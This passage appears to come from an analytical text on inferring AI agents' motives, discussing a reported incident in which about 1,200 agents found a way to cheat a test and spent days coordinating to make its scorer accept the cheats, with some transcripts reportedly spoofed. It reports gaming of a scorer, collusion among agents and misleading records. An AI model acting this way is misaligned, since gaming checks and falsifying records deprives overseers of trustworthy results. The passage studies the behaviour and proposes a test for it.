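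According to a summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the test, and that they then worked together for several days to make the scorer accept their cheats.

This counts against two simpler descriptions. If the agents had wanted only to solve the test problems, they would have had little reason to spend days on the scorer. If they had wanted above all to damage Hugging Face, it would be hard to explain why so much of their work concerned the scorer.

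But the agents may have been interested in the scorer as a means to something else. They may have wanted a high score, or wanted the test to record that they had completed their task, and either would give them a reason to find out how the scorer worked. To distinguish these motives from curiosity about the scorer, we would need to know what the agents did when understanding it no longer helped their score. The roughly 1,200 agents may also have had different motives, with some pursuing a score and others doing what the rest asked.

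The records add to the uncertainty. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so a transcript does not always show accurately what an agent did or why. Even an accurate transcript gives only the reasons the agent wrote down, and a model's stated preferences can, as we have seen, change easily with the wording of a question. The inference is more secure where the agents' messages agree with several days of demanding effort, since the effort is evidence of an aim regardless of what the agents wrote. To test it further, researchers could run the same agents in a sealed copy of the test, with a scorer that the agents could understand but not deceive, and see whether the agents reduced their effort.
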